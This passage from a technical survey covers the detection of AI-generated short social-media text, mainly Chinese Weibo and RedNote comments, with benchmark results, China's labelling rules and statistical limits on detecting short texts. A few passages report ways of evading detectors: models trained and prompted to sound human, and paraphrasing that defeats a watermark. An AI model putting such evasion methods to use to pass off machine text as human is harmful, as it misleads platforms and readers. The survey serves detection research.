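| 这 / 电影 / 真 / 的 / 一般 / 般 / 吧 | 7 | 1.3 |

Average word length was the most important feature in Pagan and colleagues' best English imitations. Here it drops by more than a quarter, although the comment is the same. The second division also produces 般, a fragment that isn't a word in this sentence, and this affects the type-token ratio and any count that relies on a word list. Counting characters avoids the problem. Chinese studies often give text length in characters, and 100 characters hold about as much content as 60 or 70 English words.

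Token-probability methods don't need a segmenter, because the measurement model has its own tokenizer. But computers store most Chinese characters as three bytes, and a tokenizer designed mainly for English may split one character into two or three fragments. The model then predicts fragments of a character's code, and a score averaged over those fragments is a less accurate measure of how predictable the words are.

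The last character of the film comment, 吧 (*ba*), is a sentence-final particle that softens the judgement, a bit like "I guess". Other particles express surprise or impatience, and a detector can count them.

Chinese commenters also have more choice in how they punctuate. They often omit the final full stop, type a space instead of a comma, or add a row of exclamation marks. The number of spaces therefore reflects the writer's style in Chinese, while in English it mostly depends on the number of words.

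Most people type Chinese by entering the sound of a word in Latin letters and picking characters from a list. A typical typo is therefore a real character with the right sound and the wrong meaning, such as 在 for 再 (both *zài*), and a program needs the context to recognise it. Some homophones are deliberate jokes, such as 神马 ("divine horse") for 什么 ("what"). Platform slang includes "yyds", the initials of a phrase meaning "eternal god", and "666", which praises someone's skill. An error counter may count the joke as a mistake, and a feature that counts digits doesn't distinguish "666" from a price.

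### Comments by Weibo's disclosed bots

Researchers seldom know which comments on a real platform came from a language model, but Weibo discloses a list of accounts run by language models. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Linguistic Differences between AI and Human Comments in Weibo*, searched for the names of these bots and collected posts from 2024 that might contain exchanges with them. They removed duplicates, posts shorter than 10 or longer than 500 characters, and accounts that interacted with bots suspiciously often. The listed bots wrote 46,021 of the 463,382 usable comments on the remaining 212,905 posts.

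Li and Zhang's experiments used 18,337 "triggered" comments, where the original post mentions a bot, and 18,337 "voluntary" ones, where a bot comments on an unrelated post. The paper gives the number of human comments as 33,674, probably a misprint for 36,674, the total number of bot comments, since it describes the set as balanced. Li and Zhang replaced all mentions, links and images with placeholders.

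They then computed 34 features for each comment.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Length and structure | 10 | Characters, words, sentences, characters per word |
| Word choice | 5 | Stop words, negations, verbs such as "think", final particles |
| Readability | 4 | Errors, rare characters, linking words |
| Symbols | 7 | Spaces, punctuation, numbers, emojis, placeholders |
| Sentiment | 8 | Overall sentiment, words for affection, anger or surprise |

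The classifier first puts all the features on the same scale by computing $z=(x-\mu)/\sigma$, where *x* is the feature's value, *μ* its mean and *σ* its standard deviation. A self-attention layer then adjusts the weight of each feature according to the values of the others. This helps because ten stop words are a lot in a 30-character comment but few in a 200-character one. Two more layers of a small neural network turn the result into a probability.

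The table shows results on a randomly chosen fifth of the comments.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 78.8% | 57.0% | 66.1% | 2 seconds |
| Random forest on word frequencies | 95.8% | 14.4% | 25.0% | 94 seconds |
| 34 features, no self-attention | 89.8% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 23 seconds |
| 34 features with self-attention | 91.1% | 92.5% | 91.8% | 31 seconds |
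| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 90.2% | 96.8% | 93.4% | 663 seconds |

RoBERTa had the highest F1 because it caught more of the bots' comments. Its precision was slightly lower, and the figures imply that RoBERTa and the self-attention classifier each wrongly flagged about one human comment in ten. Self-attention improved F1 by only 1.1 points, so most of the stylometric classifier's success came from the features and the rest of the network. The classifiers in the first two rows are a weak comparison because they used word frequencies instead of the 34 features. A random forest might do much better with those 34 features.

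The classifier missed 5.26% of triggered comments and 11.94% of voluntary ones. Li and Zhang illustrate the difference with two posts. In the first, a user asks which Weibo friend suits them best. Two bot comments each name a friend and urge the user to talk to that friend. One compares the pair to melting Arctic ice that brings warmth and sweetness, and the other predicts that the friend's charm and the user's humour will certainly create sparks.

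In the second post, a user wonders why bonds between people end so suddenly. A bot replies that life is like a bus journey, where some people get on, others get off, and they part naturally when they reach their stop. A human user replies that they long to go back to a certain time, but suppress the feeling and keep telling themselves to move forward. The table gives a few counts from the original Chinese.

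| Comment | Chinese characters | Sentences | Exclamation marks | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot on friendship, first | 36 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bot on friendship, second | 35 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Bot on the bus journey | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person on the past | 50 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The two comments on friendship follow the same template, so a classifier trained on a few like them should recognise others. The bus comment has no exclamation marks or mentions and, like many human comments, no final full stop. It is also shorter than the human reply, although the bots' comments were longer on average, so judging this pair by length would give the wrong answer.

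A reader might suspect the bot because it answers a sad post with a neat saying about life, while the person talks about their own feelings. None of the 34 features measures metaphor or the use of personal experience. The classifier also doesn't use the original post, so it can't account for how well a comment answers that post.

Length may still explain part of the overall result. Over 70% of comments had at most 60 characters, but the bots' comments tended to be longer, and the counts of sentences, words and characters were among the most influential features. Li and Zhang did not test on comments of equal length.

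They also split the data by comment, not by account. Of the 6,358 bot comments in the test set that the paper breaks down by type of bot, two official Weibo reply bots wrote 3,329, and four bots that offer services such as psychological tests wrote 1,789. With a random split, the training set would contain roughly four times as many comments by the same six accounts, so the classifier may have learned to recognise these particular bots.

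The result for blogger assistants, bots that reply to comments on a blogger's behalf, comes closest to a test on unfamiliar accounts. Their 117 test comments came from 115 accounts, and recall was lower for them than for any other type. Li and Zhang attribute this to the bots' personalised settings. Another possible reason is that the training set had few examples from each account.

Results by month have a similar weakness. F1 was stable from July 2024 on, even as companies deployed upgraded bots, but the classifier had been trained on comments from the same months. A better test would be to train it on comments from the first half of the year and evaluate it on comments from the second half.

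The biggest uncertainty is whether these findings apply to covert accounts. Operators of disclosed bots have no reason to disguise them, whereas someone running fake accounts can tell a model to avoid flattery and exclamation marks. The bot labels are more reliable than the annotators' judgements in SAID. The human labels are less certain, because "human" only means that an account was not on Weibo's list, so undisclosed bots count as human, as do people who paste in a chatbot's answer.

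### Longer posts on RedNote

RedNote posts give a detector more text. For *RedNote-Vibe*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 148,000 posts from October 2020 to July 2025, on subjects such as travel, pets and relationships. They left out posts with fewer than 100 Chinese characters, which were mainly images. The average post length ranged from 191 characters for fashion to 529 for sports.

The human half of the labelled data consists of posts from before November 2022. For the other half, seventeen models from six companies each wrote at least 1,000 posts. Every prompt included a human post and asked for a new one on a similar theme, of about the same length and in the same colloquial style, with informal punctuation and possibly a few small mistakes. This removes some of the easy clues in the Weibo data, such as the difference in length.

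Li and colleagues also built a detector, PLAD, which uses 31 features from psycholinguistics, the study of how people produce and understand language. The features cover emotion and social connection, reasoning and narrative, vocabulary and style, and the flow of the text. A program calculates the simple ones, such as emoji density, and the language model Qwen-turbo scores the others from 0 to 1 using written criteria. The criteria for emotional intensity include the example of a furious rant in capital letters, which scores only 0.3 because its emotion is extreme and never varies.

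PLAD passes the 31 numbers to a set of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The table compares PLAD's accuracy with that of other detectors on the same test posts.

| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PLAD | 89.62% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 89.52% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 88.24% |
| StyloAI, an earlier stylometric detector | 77.90% |
| Binoculars | 77.89% |

PLAD outperforms RoBERTa by only one post in a thousand, and it costs much more to run because a language model has to assess each post. Its main advantage is that people can examine the features, but this depends on how well Qwen-turbo's scores match human judgement. On a separate set of human-rated texts, its scores had a correlation with the human ratings of 0.72 for concreteness, 0.79 for sentiment and 0.77 for formality. These correlations are good, but subtler features such as "perspectival complexity"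 may be harder to score.

Removing the vocabulary and style group lowered macro F1 the most, from 88.0% to 85.0%. Removing any other group lowered it by less than two points. The machine posts had a more regular rhythm and fewer hesitations and self-corrections, even though the prompt had encouraged small mistakes.

Li and colleagues also tested whether PLAD could name the company behind a post already known to be machine-generated when the model that wrote it was absent from the training data. They left OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 out of the training data but kept other models by the same companies. PLAD attributed 56% of o3's posts to OpenAI, compared with 25% for BERT. It attributed 58% of Gemini 2.5's posts to Google, compared with 52% for BERT.

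Random guessing among six companies would be right about 17% of the time, so models from the same company do seem to share a style. But a classifier can also score well on this measure by naming OpenAI too often. More importantly, the test included no human posts, so it doesn't show whether PLAD can distinguish a new model's posts from a person's.

To study unlabeled recent posts, the researchers raised PLAD's threshold to 0.9, at which it wrongly flagged 4.9% of human posts from before ChatGPT. They then looked at 829 authors with at least four posts. PLAD flagged no posts by 570 authors, every post by 230, and some but not all posts by the other 29.

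The mixed group is surprisingly small. If false positives occurred at random, about 18% of authors who never used AI would have at least one flagged post among four ($1-0.951^4$). This suggests that PLAD's errors cluster by author, and some of the 230 "AI-reliant" authors may be people whose own style resembles a model's. The paper also reports that the mixed group got the most engagement, but 29 authors are too few to support a firm conclusion.

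### How the signs compare with English

Punctuation seems less useful on Weibo than in some English data. Li and Zhang measured a feature's importance by its average weight in the self-attention layer, and symbols ranked below sentiment, length and stop words. They contrasted this with an earlier study of English Twitter timelines in which punctuation was a key marker, and suggested that punctuation conventions differ between Chinese and Western social media.

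Their data suggest a more specific explanation. Human comments on Weibo fell into three clusters, with no punctuation, normal punctuation or far too much, while bot comments were spread around the normal level. Punctuation can therefore help identify people at either extreme, but not those who punctuate normally. The low ranking may also exaggerate the difference from English, because the classifier has separate features for punctuation overall, common marks and uncommon marks, and the weight could be split among them.

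Words for affection, happiness and surprise had the highest attention weights on Weibo, but removing the emotion features made almost no difference in El Attar and colleagues' English experiments. The two results may not conflict, because an attention weight doesn't measure how much accuracy falls when a feature is removed. Emotion could also have mattered on Weibo because of the bots' design, since the comments about friendship read as if someone had prompted the bots to be charming. But machine posts on RedNote also scored higher for emotion than human posts, even though their prompts asked only for an imitation of a human post.

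Some other signs are similar in both languages. Weibo's bots often used "think" and words meaning "absolutely" or "certainly", much as chatbots writing in English use some words unusually often. The bots made few errors. Most human comments had none, but a distinct group had many, which Li and Zhang think may reflect deliberate slang. On RedNote, machine posts had a higher type-token ratio than human ones, as in Shan and colleagues' English data.

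### Moving to another genre or generator

*C-ReD* tests how well detectors perform when the genre of Chinese text changes. Five of its nine generators are Chinese models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. The two genres closest to social media are film reviews from Douban and answers from Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. The reviews are 100 to 200 "words" long, which almost certainly means characters, since the Chinese prompts set length in characters.

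The table shows AUROC averaged over all nine generators. LAPD is a recent token-probability method that looks for traces of instruction tuning. The last two rows are for a RoBERTa classifier that OpenAI built in 2019 to detect GPT-2, before and after further training on C-ReD.

| Detector | Film reviews | Zhihu answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.70 | 0.84 |
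| LAPD | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa, as released | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa, after training | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Plain log-likelihood did better than Fast-DetectGPT, the reverse of the usual order in English. The measurement model is a likely reason. Both methods used GPT-J, a 2021 model trained mostly on English, and its estimates of expected surprise, which only Fast-DetectGPT needs, are probably poor for Chinese. Results also varied widely by generator. On film reviews, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.91 for text from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.41 for text from DeepSeek-R1.

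The trained RoBERTa's near-perfect score on film reviews is somewhat suspect. It started from an English model whose tokenizer breaks up Chinese characters, so it may have relied on something simpler than the wording. When the researchers cleaned the human reviews, they restored missing punctuation and merged each review into one paragraph. The restored punctuation could be a clue that real reviews don't contain. The cleaning also removed many people's habit of leaving punctuation out.

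Transfer between genres depended on the direction. The next table gives AUROC for the same RoBERTa model trained on a single genre, with GPT-4o as the only generator.

| Trained on | Film reviews | Zhihu answers | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Zhihu answers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| News | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A classifier trained on film reviews performed close to chance on news, while one trained on Zhihu answers did well on all three genres. The reviews cover only 28 films and vary little in length, which may be why they made poor training data for other genres.

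Training and testing a detector on the same genre did not guarantee good detection. RoBERTa was trained on Zhihu answers by seven models, then tested on Chinese answers from another benchmark, M4. Training raised its AUROC from 0.61 to 0.82 on ChatGPT's answers, but only from 0.64 to 0.65 on answers by davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

Examples in the prompt helped chatbots even more than training helped RoBERTa. When the C-ReD researchers asked GPT-4o whether a film review came from a person or a machine, it identified 0.2% of Qwen2.5's reviews as machine-generated. With three pairs of human and machine reviews in the prompt, it identified 89.5% and still labelled 99.7% of human reviews correctly. Without examples, the 2026 models that Yuan and colleagues tested did much better than GPT-4o, though not on Chinese comments.

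The Chinese data in *MAGA-Bench* (Song, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) include comments from Weibo and RedNote and replies from Baidu Tieba, a large discussion forum, along with seven other kinds of text. Each of the ten sources supplies 7,200 human texts, and twelve models generated matching texts from the titles. A model commenting on a RedNote post therefore received the post's title but not its pictures, which a human commenter could discuss.

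Song and colleagues made a second version of the machine texts meant to sound more human. They gave the models roles to play, used another model to improve the prompts, trained some of the generators to evade detectors, and had each model criticise and revise its own draft. Only four of the detectors they considered were suitable for Chinese. The average AUROC of these four fell by 2.3 points on the more human-like texts, compared with 8.1 points for twelve detectors in English. The two averages cover different detectors, so the difference doesn't show that Chinese detectors are more robust.

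A RoBERTa classifier trained on the more human-like texts did slightly better on Chinese texts from other benchmarks than one trained on the ordinary versions. Its average AUROC was 0.9 points higher, and its accuracy at a 5% FPR was 3.0 points higher. All these Chinese averages mix Weibo comments with news, encyclopedia entries and academic abstracts, so the changes on comments alone may be larger.

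### Text that a model wrote only in part

Many people use a model to finish or reword a draft. *C-HAT-Bench* (Yang, Luo et al., 2026) tests how this affects detection in Chinese. It uses 5,000 human texts, 1,000 each from news, law, literature, an encyclopedia and Zhihu, and about 240,000 variants that six models produced from them. Only the Zhihu answers are social media.

In the baseline texts, a model continued the first 30 tokens of a human original. In other variants, a model replaced part of the original, reworded all of it, or wrote a new text from instructions. The table gives AUROC for three of the 17 detectors. SpecDetect looks for patterns in how token probabilities vary through the text, and BLOOMZ-3B is a trained classifier built on a multilingual language model.

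| Text | Binoculars | SpecDetect | BLOOMZ-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation of 30 human tokens | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 15–35% replaced, in separate places | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50–75% replaced, in separate places | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Light rewriting | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Deep rewriting | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| New text, brief instructions | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| New text, detailed instructions | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

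Across all the detectors, AUROC averaged 12.0% lower for the ten other kinds of text than for continuations. The maximum drop the paper reports, 44.4%, is misleading because it comes from the detector RADAR, which was barely better than guessing even for continuations. Its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.30.

The narrow definition counts corrected text as human, so a low score for light rewriting is not necessarily a failure. The last two rows are more worrying because a model produced all the wording in both. Brief instructions gave only the task, while detailed ones also listed the key content and the genre's conventions. BLOOMZ-3B distinguished text generated from brief instructions from human text almost perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.77 for text generated from detailed instructions. Someone who tells a model exactly what to post may therefore be harder to catch than someone who just gives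 it a topic.

Zhihu answers were less useful as training data in Yang and colleagues' study than in C-ReD. The researchers trained a Chinese classifier on one kind of text at a time. Its accuracy on the other four kinds of text averaged 87.5% after training on news but 79.9% after training on Zhihu answers, with only 61.8% on legal texts. C-ReD had no legal texts, which may partly explain the disagreement. Yang and colleagues' figures are optimistic because they chose each threshold using the labels of the test texts, which wouldn't be available on a real platform.

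### What China's labelling rules require

Chinese platforms also have a legal reason to look for machine-generated text. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content* in March 2025, and they took effect on September 1. Article 6 requires platforms to check the metadata of uploaded files for a hidden label and, depending on what they find, to place a clear notice near the content.

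| What the platform finds | What the notice must tell the public |
|---|---|
| The metadata identifies the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares the content AI-generated | The content may be AI-generated |
| No hidden label or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of generation | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

In all three cases, the platform must also add information to the file's metadata, including the platform's name or code and a number for the content. It has to give users a way to label their posts and remind them to declare AI-generated material.

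These checks suit images and videos better than comments. A pasted comment has no file metadata, so the first check finds nothing. Companies that run text generators must label their output visibly, but they may put the label next to the text in the chat window instead of in the text itself, so the label can be lost when someone copies the answer.

That leaves the user's declaration and the "other traces". Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or hide a label. The Measures don't specify how a platform should look for other traces, how accurate its method must be or how short a text it should judge. If someone removes or hides a label anyway and posts a sentence like the one about the bus journey, the platform may have little to examine except the 26 characters and the account that posted them.

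## Why short comments are harder to classify

A comment of 26 characters is hard to classify because each word gives only a little evidence about who wrote it. That evidence adds up over a long post, but in a short comment the total is so small that chance can easily outweigh it, and some short comments give no evidence at all.

### How evidence adds up over a text

The best possible test compares the probability *m* that a machine would write a text with the probability *h* that a person would. The logarithm of the ratio is a sum over the text's *n* tokens:

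$$\Lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{m(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{h(x_i\mid x_{<i})}$$

A positive total points to a machine. Nobody knows *h* exactly, so real detectors can only approximate this sum.

Suppose that each token's term is on average 0.2 standard deviations higher in machine text than in human text, and that the terms are independent. Over *n* tokens, the gap between the two averages grows to 0.2*n*. The standard deviation of the total grows only as √*n*, because random ups and downs partly cancel. The separation between human and machine texts, in standard deviations, is therefore

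$$d=\frac{0.2\,n}{\sqrt{n}}=0.2\sqrt{n}$$

If the totals follow two normal curves of equal width, AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$ and the TPR at a 1% FPR is $\Phi(d-2.33)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. The table gives the results, with two extra columns for tokens that are not independent.

| Tokens | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | AUROC, dependent tokens | TPR at 1% FPR, dependent tokens |
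|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.74 | 8% | 0.68 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 37% | 0.85 | 20% |
| 400 | 0.998 | 95% | 0.98 | 73% |

For a five-token comment like "that movie was so mid", the model gives an AUROC of 0.62 and a TPR of 3%, even with independent tokens. These figures are model estimates, not measurements, and the 0.2 is assumed.

In real text, neighbouring tokens often repeat the same evidence. A writer who starts formally will probably continue that way, so the tenth formal word adds less evidence than the first. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) accounts for this by replacing *n* with ρ*n*, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If each token's evidence correlates at 0.3 with the previous token's, and the correlation fades steadily with distance, ρ is (1 − 0.3)/(1 + 0.3), or about 0.54. A hundred tokens are then worth about 54 independent ones. The last two columns of the table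 use this value.

Janga and Zhan also turn the calculation around to find the shortest text on which a detector can reach a chosen TPR. In the simple case above, catching 80% of machine texts at a 1% FPR takes

$$n=\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{2.33+0.84}{0.2}\right)^2$$

tokens, where 0.84 is the point with 80% of a normal curve below it. That is about 250 tokens if they are independent and 470 if ρ is 0.54. Halving the evidence per token to 0.1 quadruples both numbers. A better choice of threshold can't make up for this.

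### What detectors achieve at each length

Janga and Zhan tested three zero-shot scores on human texts from Wikipedia, news and Amazon reviews, and on machine texts by Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They cut every text to fixed token lengths and set a separate threshold for each. The table shows the TPR at a nominal 5% FPR.

| Tokens | Log-likelihood | Log-rank | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 2.9% | 10.5% |
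| 20 | 5.1% | 4.6% | 13.0% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 9.4% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 21.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 37.0% | 59.1% |

Binoculars' detection rates fit the square-root rule quite well. Under the model's assumptions, they imply a shift of roughly 0.10 to 0.13 standard deviations per token at every length, a little over half the 0.2 assumed above.

Log-likelihood does not fit the rule. At 10 tokens, it caught fewer machine texts than random flagging would. As length fell from 200 tokens to 10, the gap between the average human and machine scores shrank from 0.46 to 0.13, while the spread among human texts more than tripled. This is probably because the opening words of any text are hard to predict, since the measurement model has no context for them. Janga and Zhan estimate that log-likelihood would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine texts at a 5% FPR, though this extrapolates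 far beyond the lengths they tested.

With a fixed threshold, the FPR also changes with text length. An average over ten tokens varies more than an average over 200, so a threshold chosen for long texts can misclassify more human texts when they are short. Janga and Zhan set the Binoculars threshold for a 5% FPR on 200-token texts. At that threshold, Binoculars wrongly flagged 29.4% of 10-token human texts. The same procedure with log-likelihood gave an FPR of only 1.0%, because short human texts were more surprising on average and so looked less machine-generated.

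Depending on the detector, short text can lead to false accusations, missed machine text, or both. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) found that a detector flagged shorter human posts more often than longer ones, even among posts above the suggested minimum of 1,000 characters. The classifier in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* made both kinds of error on short texts. The most common length was 14 words among the machine texts it missed and 34 words among the human texts it wrongly flagged.

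*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent results by length for real social media posts. The researchers told two open-weight models to imitate Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages and to match the length of each user's real message. The table shows AUROC by length in characters. The first two detectors had no training on these data, while the last was an XLM-RoBERTa encoder fine-tuned on them.

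| Detector | Up to 50 | 50–150 | Over 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Classifier trained on MultiSocial | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Classifier trained on these data | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Every detector did better on longer messages, but training made a larger difference than length. If the shortest messages average about ten tokens, the result for Binoculars implies a shift of 0.13 standard deviations per token, close to the estimate from Janga and Zhan's data. The result for the last classifier, which was trained on messages by the same two generators, implies 0.63, nearly five times as much. The evidence per token in a short text therefore depends on how well the detector is fitted to the generator's patterns.

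The same classifier did much worse in Chinese, with an AUROC of 0.73 over all lengths, compared with at least 0.93 in each of the other 16 languages. Trokhymovych and colleagues don't explain the gap.

### Comments that carry no evidence

Training can't help when people and machines write the same thing equally often. Suppose that replies to a wedding photo take only four forms, with these invented frequencies:

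| Reply | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| "Congratulations!" | 50% | 50% |
| "So happy for you both!" | 20% | 20% |
| "omg finally" | 20% | 5% |
| "Wishing you a lifetime of joy together" | 10% | 25% |

The ratio *m*/*h* for "Congratulations!" is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so reading it gives a moderator no more reason to suspect a machine. "Omg finally" is just as short but favours a human author by four to one, which shows that shortness alone doesn't make a comment uninformative.

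Tian, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Multiscale Positive-Unlabeled Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, give the example of a question about the date of US Independence Day. The human answer is "Independence Day is annually celebrated on July 4th" and the machine's is "The Independence Day of the United States is celebrated on July 4th". These answers differ slightly, but if both had contained only the date, nothing would distinguish them.

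A detector that must answer "human" or "machine" will label such comments anyway. Detectors that score token probabilities tend to label them "machine", as they do birthday greetings. The correct output is that the text doesn't contain enough evidence to decide.

### A limit on detection and a reply to it

The wedding replies also illustrate a general limit on detection. The total variation distance (TV) between two sources is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between their probabilities of producing a text in the set. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability for each text, which is 0.15 for the table above. TV ranges from 0, when the sources are identical, to 1, when they never produce the same text.

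No detector's TPR can exceed its FPR by more than TV. With a TV of 0.15, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human replies can catch at most 16% of machine ones. Plotting this maximum TPR against the FPR and taking the area underneath gives

$$\text{AUROC}\le\frac12+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

For the wedding replies, the limit is 0.64, and the best possible detector reaches 0.63.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar et al., 2023) proves this limit for any two sources, without assumptions about how people or models write. To conclude that detection will become unreliable, one must also assume that TV is small or will become small as models improve. The paper offers some support for this assumption from simulated data and estimates of TV, but notes that TV is hard to estimate from a limited number of texts.

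In the experiments, repeatedly paraphrasing news passages of about 300 tokens cut a watermark detector's true positive rate from 99.3% to 9.7% at a 1% false positive rate. This is a serious failure of that detector, but it doesn't show that paraphrased text has the same distribution as human text, so a better detector might still tell them apart.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a detector often has more than one sample to examine. If the samples are independent and all come from the same source, the TV between *n* human samples and *n* machine samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows. The limit on AUROC then also approaches 1. When the TV for a single sample is δ, they give the number of samples needed for an AUROC of ε as being of the order of

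$$n\sim\frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$$

Halving δ therefore quadruples the number of samples needed, while raising the target AUROC from 0.90 to 0.99 only doubles it. The argument holds only if δ is above zero. It also concerns the best possible detector, which, unlike any real detector, knows the exact probability of every text under both sources.

Chakraborty and colleagues extend the result to dependent samples by adding terms to their formula that grow with the number of related samples in each group and with how strongly those samples depend on one another. For example, twenty posts from one account that use the same template contain much less evidence than twenty unrelated posts.

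The model with 0.2 standard deviations per token shows that the two results are compatible. For each text length, the table gives the TV between human and machine texts, the limit that follows from it, and the AUROC of the model's best detector.

| Independent tokens | TV | Limit on AUROC | AUROC in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
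| 400 | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The limit applies in every row and rises with the amount of text. Sadasivan and colleagues examine how it changes for a text of fixed length as models come closer to human writing. Chakraborty and colleagues reply by holding the difference between the sources constant and adding more text. Their result helps someone who can pool an account's posts, but not a moderator who has to judge a single ten-word comment.

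The experiments behind the reply are weaker than the mathematics. Chakraborty and colleagues estimated that the best possible AUROC rises from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences. But most six-word sequences occur only once in a small collection, so two sets of human texts would also appear to differ more as the sequences got longer. In another test, giving a simple classifier two samples instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Under the normal model, a second independent sample would raise it only to about 0.81, so something else probably helped, perhaps how the team built the pairs.

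### Treating short machine text as partly unlabelled

Texts that give no evidence of who wrote them also cause problems in training. If a machine wrote "July 4th", the usual method labels it as machine text and penalises the classifier for classifying it as human. People write the same thing, so the classifier can reduce the penalty only by learning coincidental patterns in the training set.

Tian and colleagues instead treat short machine texts as partly unlabelled. They adapt positive-unlabelled learning, a method for data where some examples belong to a known class and the rest could belong to either. In their paper "positive" means human, the reverse of its meaning in "false positive". The basic loss is

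$$R=\pi R_H^{\text{human}}+\max\left(0,\;R_U^{\text{machine}}-\pi R_H^{\text{machine}}\right)$$

Here $R_H^{\text{human}}$ is the average loss on human texts when the correct answer is "human", and $R_H^{\text{machine}}$ is what that loss would be if the correct answer were "machine". $R_U^{\text{machine}}$ is the average loss on the unlabelled texts with "machine" as the correct answer. The prior π is the assumed share of unlabelled texts that belong with the human texts.

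The subtraction removes the part of the loss that comes from those human-like texts. If $R_U^{\text{machine}}$ is 0.9, $R_H^{\text{machine}}$ is 2.0 and π is 0.3, the human-like texts account for 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6 of the loss, which leaves 0.3 for the texts that look machine-written. The maximum keeps this estimate from falling below zero. Tian and colleagues add 0.4 times this loss to the ordinary one, so the original label of a short machine text still affects training.

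Their multiscale version makes π depend on text length. They imagine a score that starts at 1 and changes with each of a text's *l* tokens. With probability *p*, a token is distinctively human and raises the score by 1/*l*. Otherwise it lowers the score by 1/*l*. The score stays between 0 and 1, and π(*l*) is its average final value. With *p* at 0.2, the value they chose, π is 0.20 for one token, 0.31 for three and 0.37 for ten, and it approaches 2*p*, or 0.40, for long texts.

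Oddly, this prior is lowest for the shortest texts, although short machine texts are the most likely to look human, so the formula subtracts less of the loss where the problem is worst. The prior also hardly changes above ten tokens, so a typical tweet gets almost the same prior as an essay.

The second, simpler part of the method deletes each sentence of a training text with a probability of 25%, so that the classifier trains on more short texts. Tian and colleagues tested the method on TweepFake, a collection of human and bot tweets from before ChatGPT, and on HC3, a collection of answers by people and ChatGPT. They trained the HC3 classifiers on full answers, then tested them on full answers and single sentences. For the tweets, which were already short, they used only the new loss. The table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa.

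| Test texts | Measure | Ordinary training | Multiscale method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Accuracy | 89.6% | 91.4% |
| English sentences | F1 | 58.6% | 85.3% |
| Chinese sentences | F1 | 83.1% | 89.4% |
| Full English answers | F1 | 97.4% | 98.4% |
| Full Chinese answers | F1 | 96.3% | 97.4% |

The improvement on English sentences is large, but most of it came from shortening the training texts. Deleting sentences from them raised F1 to 82.8% without the new loss, while using the new loss without the deletions lowered it to 45.3%. In Chinese, the deletions alone gave 84.8% and the loss alone 83.5%, so combining the two mattered more, though the results varied by several points between training runs. Using a prior that depends on length instead of a constant one added only 1.8 points on English sentences, which is within that variation.

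HC3 also contains a giveaway that matters especially in single sentences. Many of its English human texts have a space before the full stop, and ChatGPT's do not. Tian and colleagues found that a rule that checks only for this space reached an F1 of 82.1% on sentences, slightly above the 81.9% that the HC3 paper reported for fine-tuned RoBERTa. They recommend removing the spaces. Their own much lower figure for ordinary training suggests they removed them before running these tests.

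All the machine text in these experiments is old, so the scores would probably differ on posts by 2026 models. The finding that training on short texts helps classify short texts is more likely to hold.

### Why a detector of Korean comments did so well

In *XDAC*, Go, Kim and colleagues (2025) report much better results on comments that average 11 words. They collected 1.3 million human comments posted on Korean news articles before ChatGPT's release and generated a million more with 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two models built for Korean. The prompts asked for informal language, emojis and one of dozens of specific sentiments. In a small test, four people judged 67% of the machine comments and 73% of the human ones to be human-written.

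The XDAC detector reached an F1 of 98.5%. It caught 99.3% of machine comments and wrongly flagged 2.6% of human ones. The table gives F1 by comment length for XDAC, the same encoder with ordinary fine-tuning, and log-likelihood.

| Words | XDAC | Ordinary fine-tuning | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 12 | 99.1% | 95.1% | 76.8% |
| 6–12 | 98.9% | 96.8% | 79.7% |
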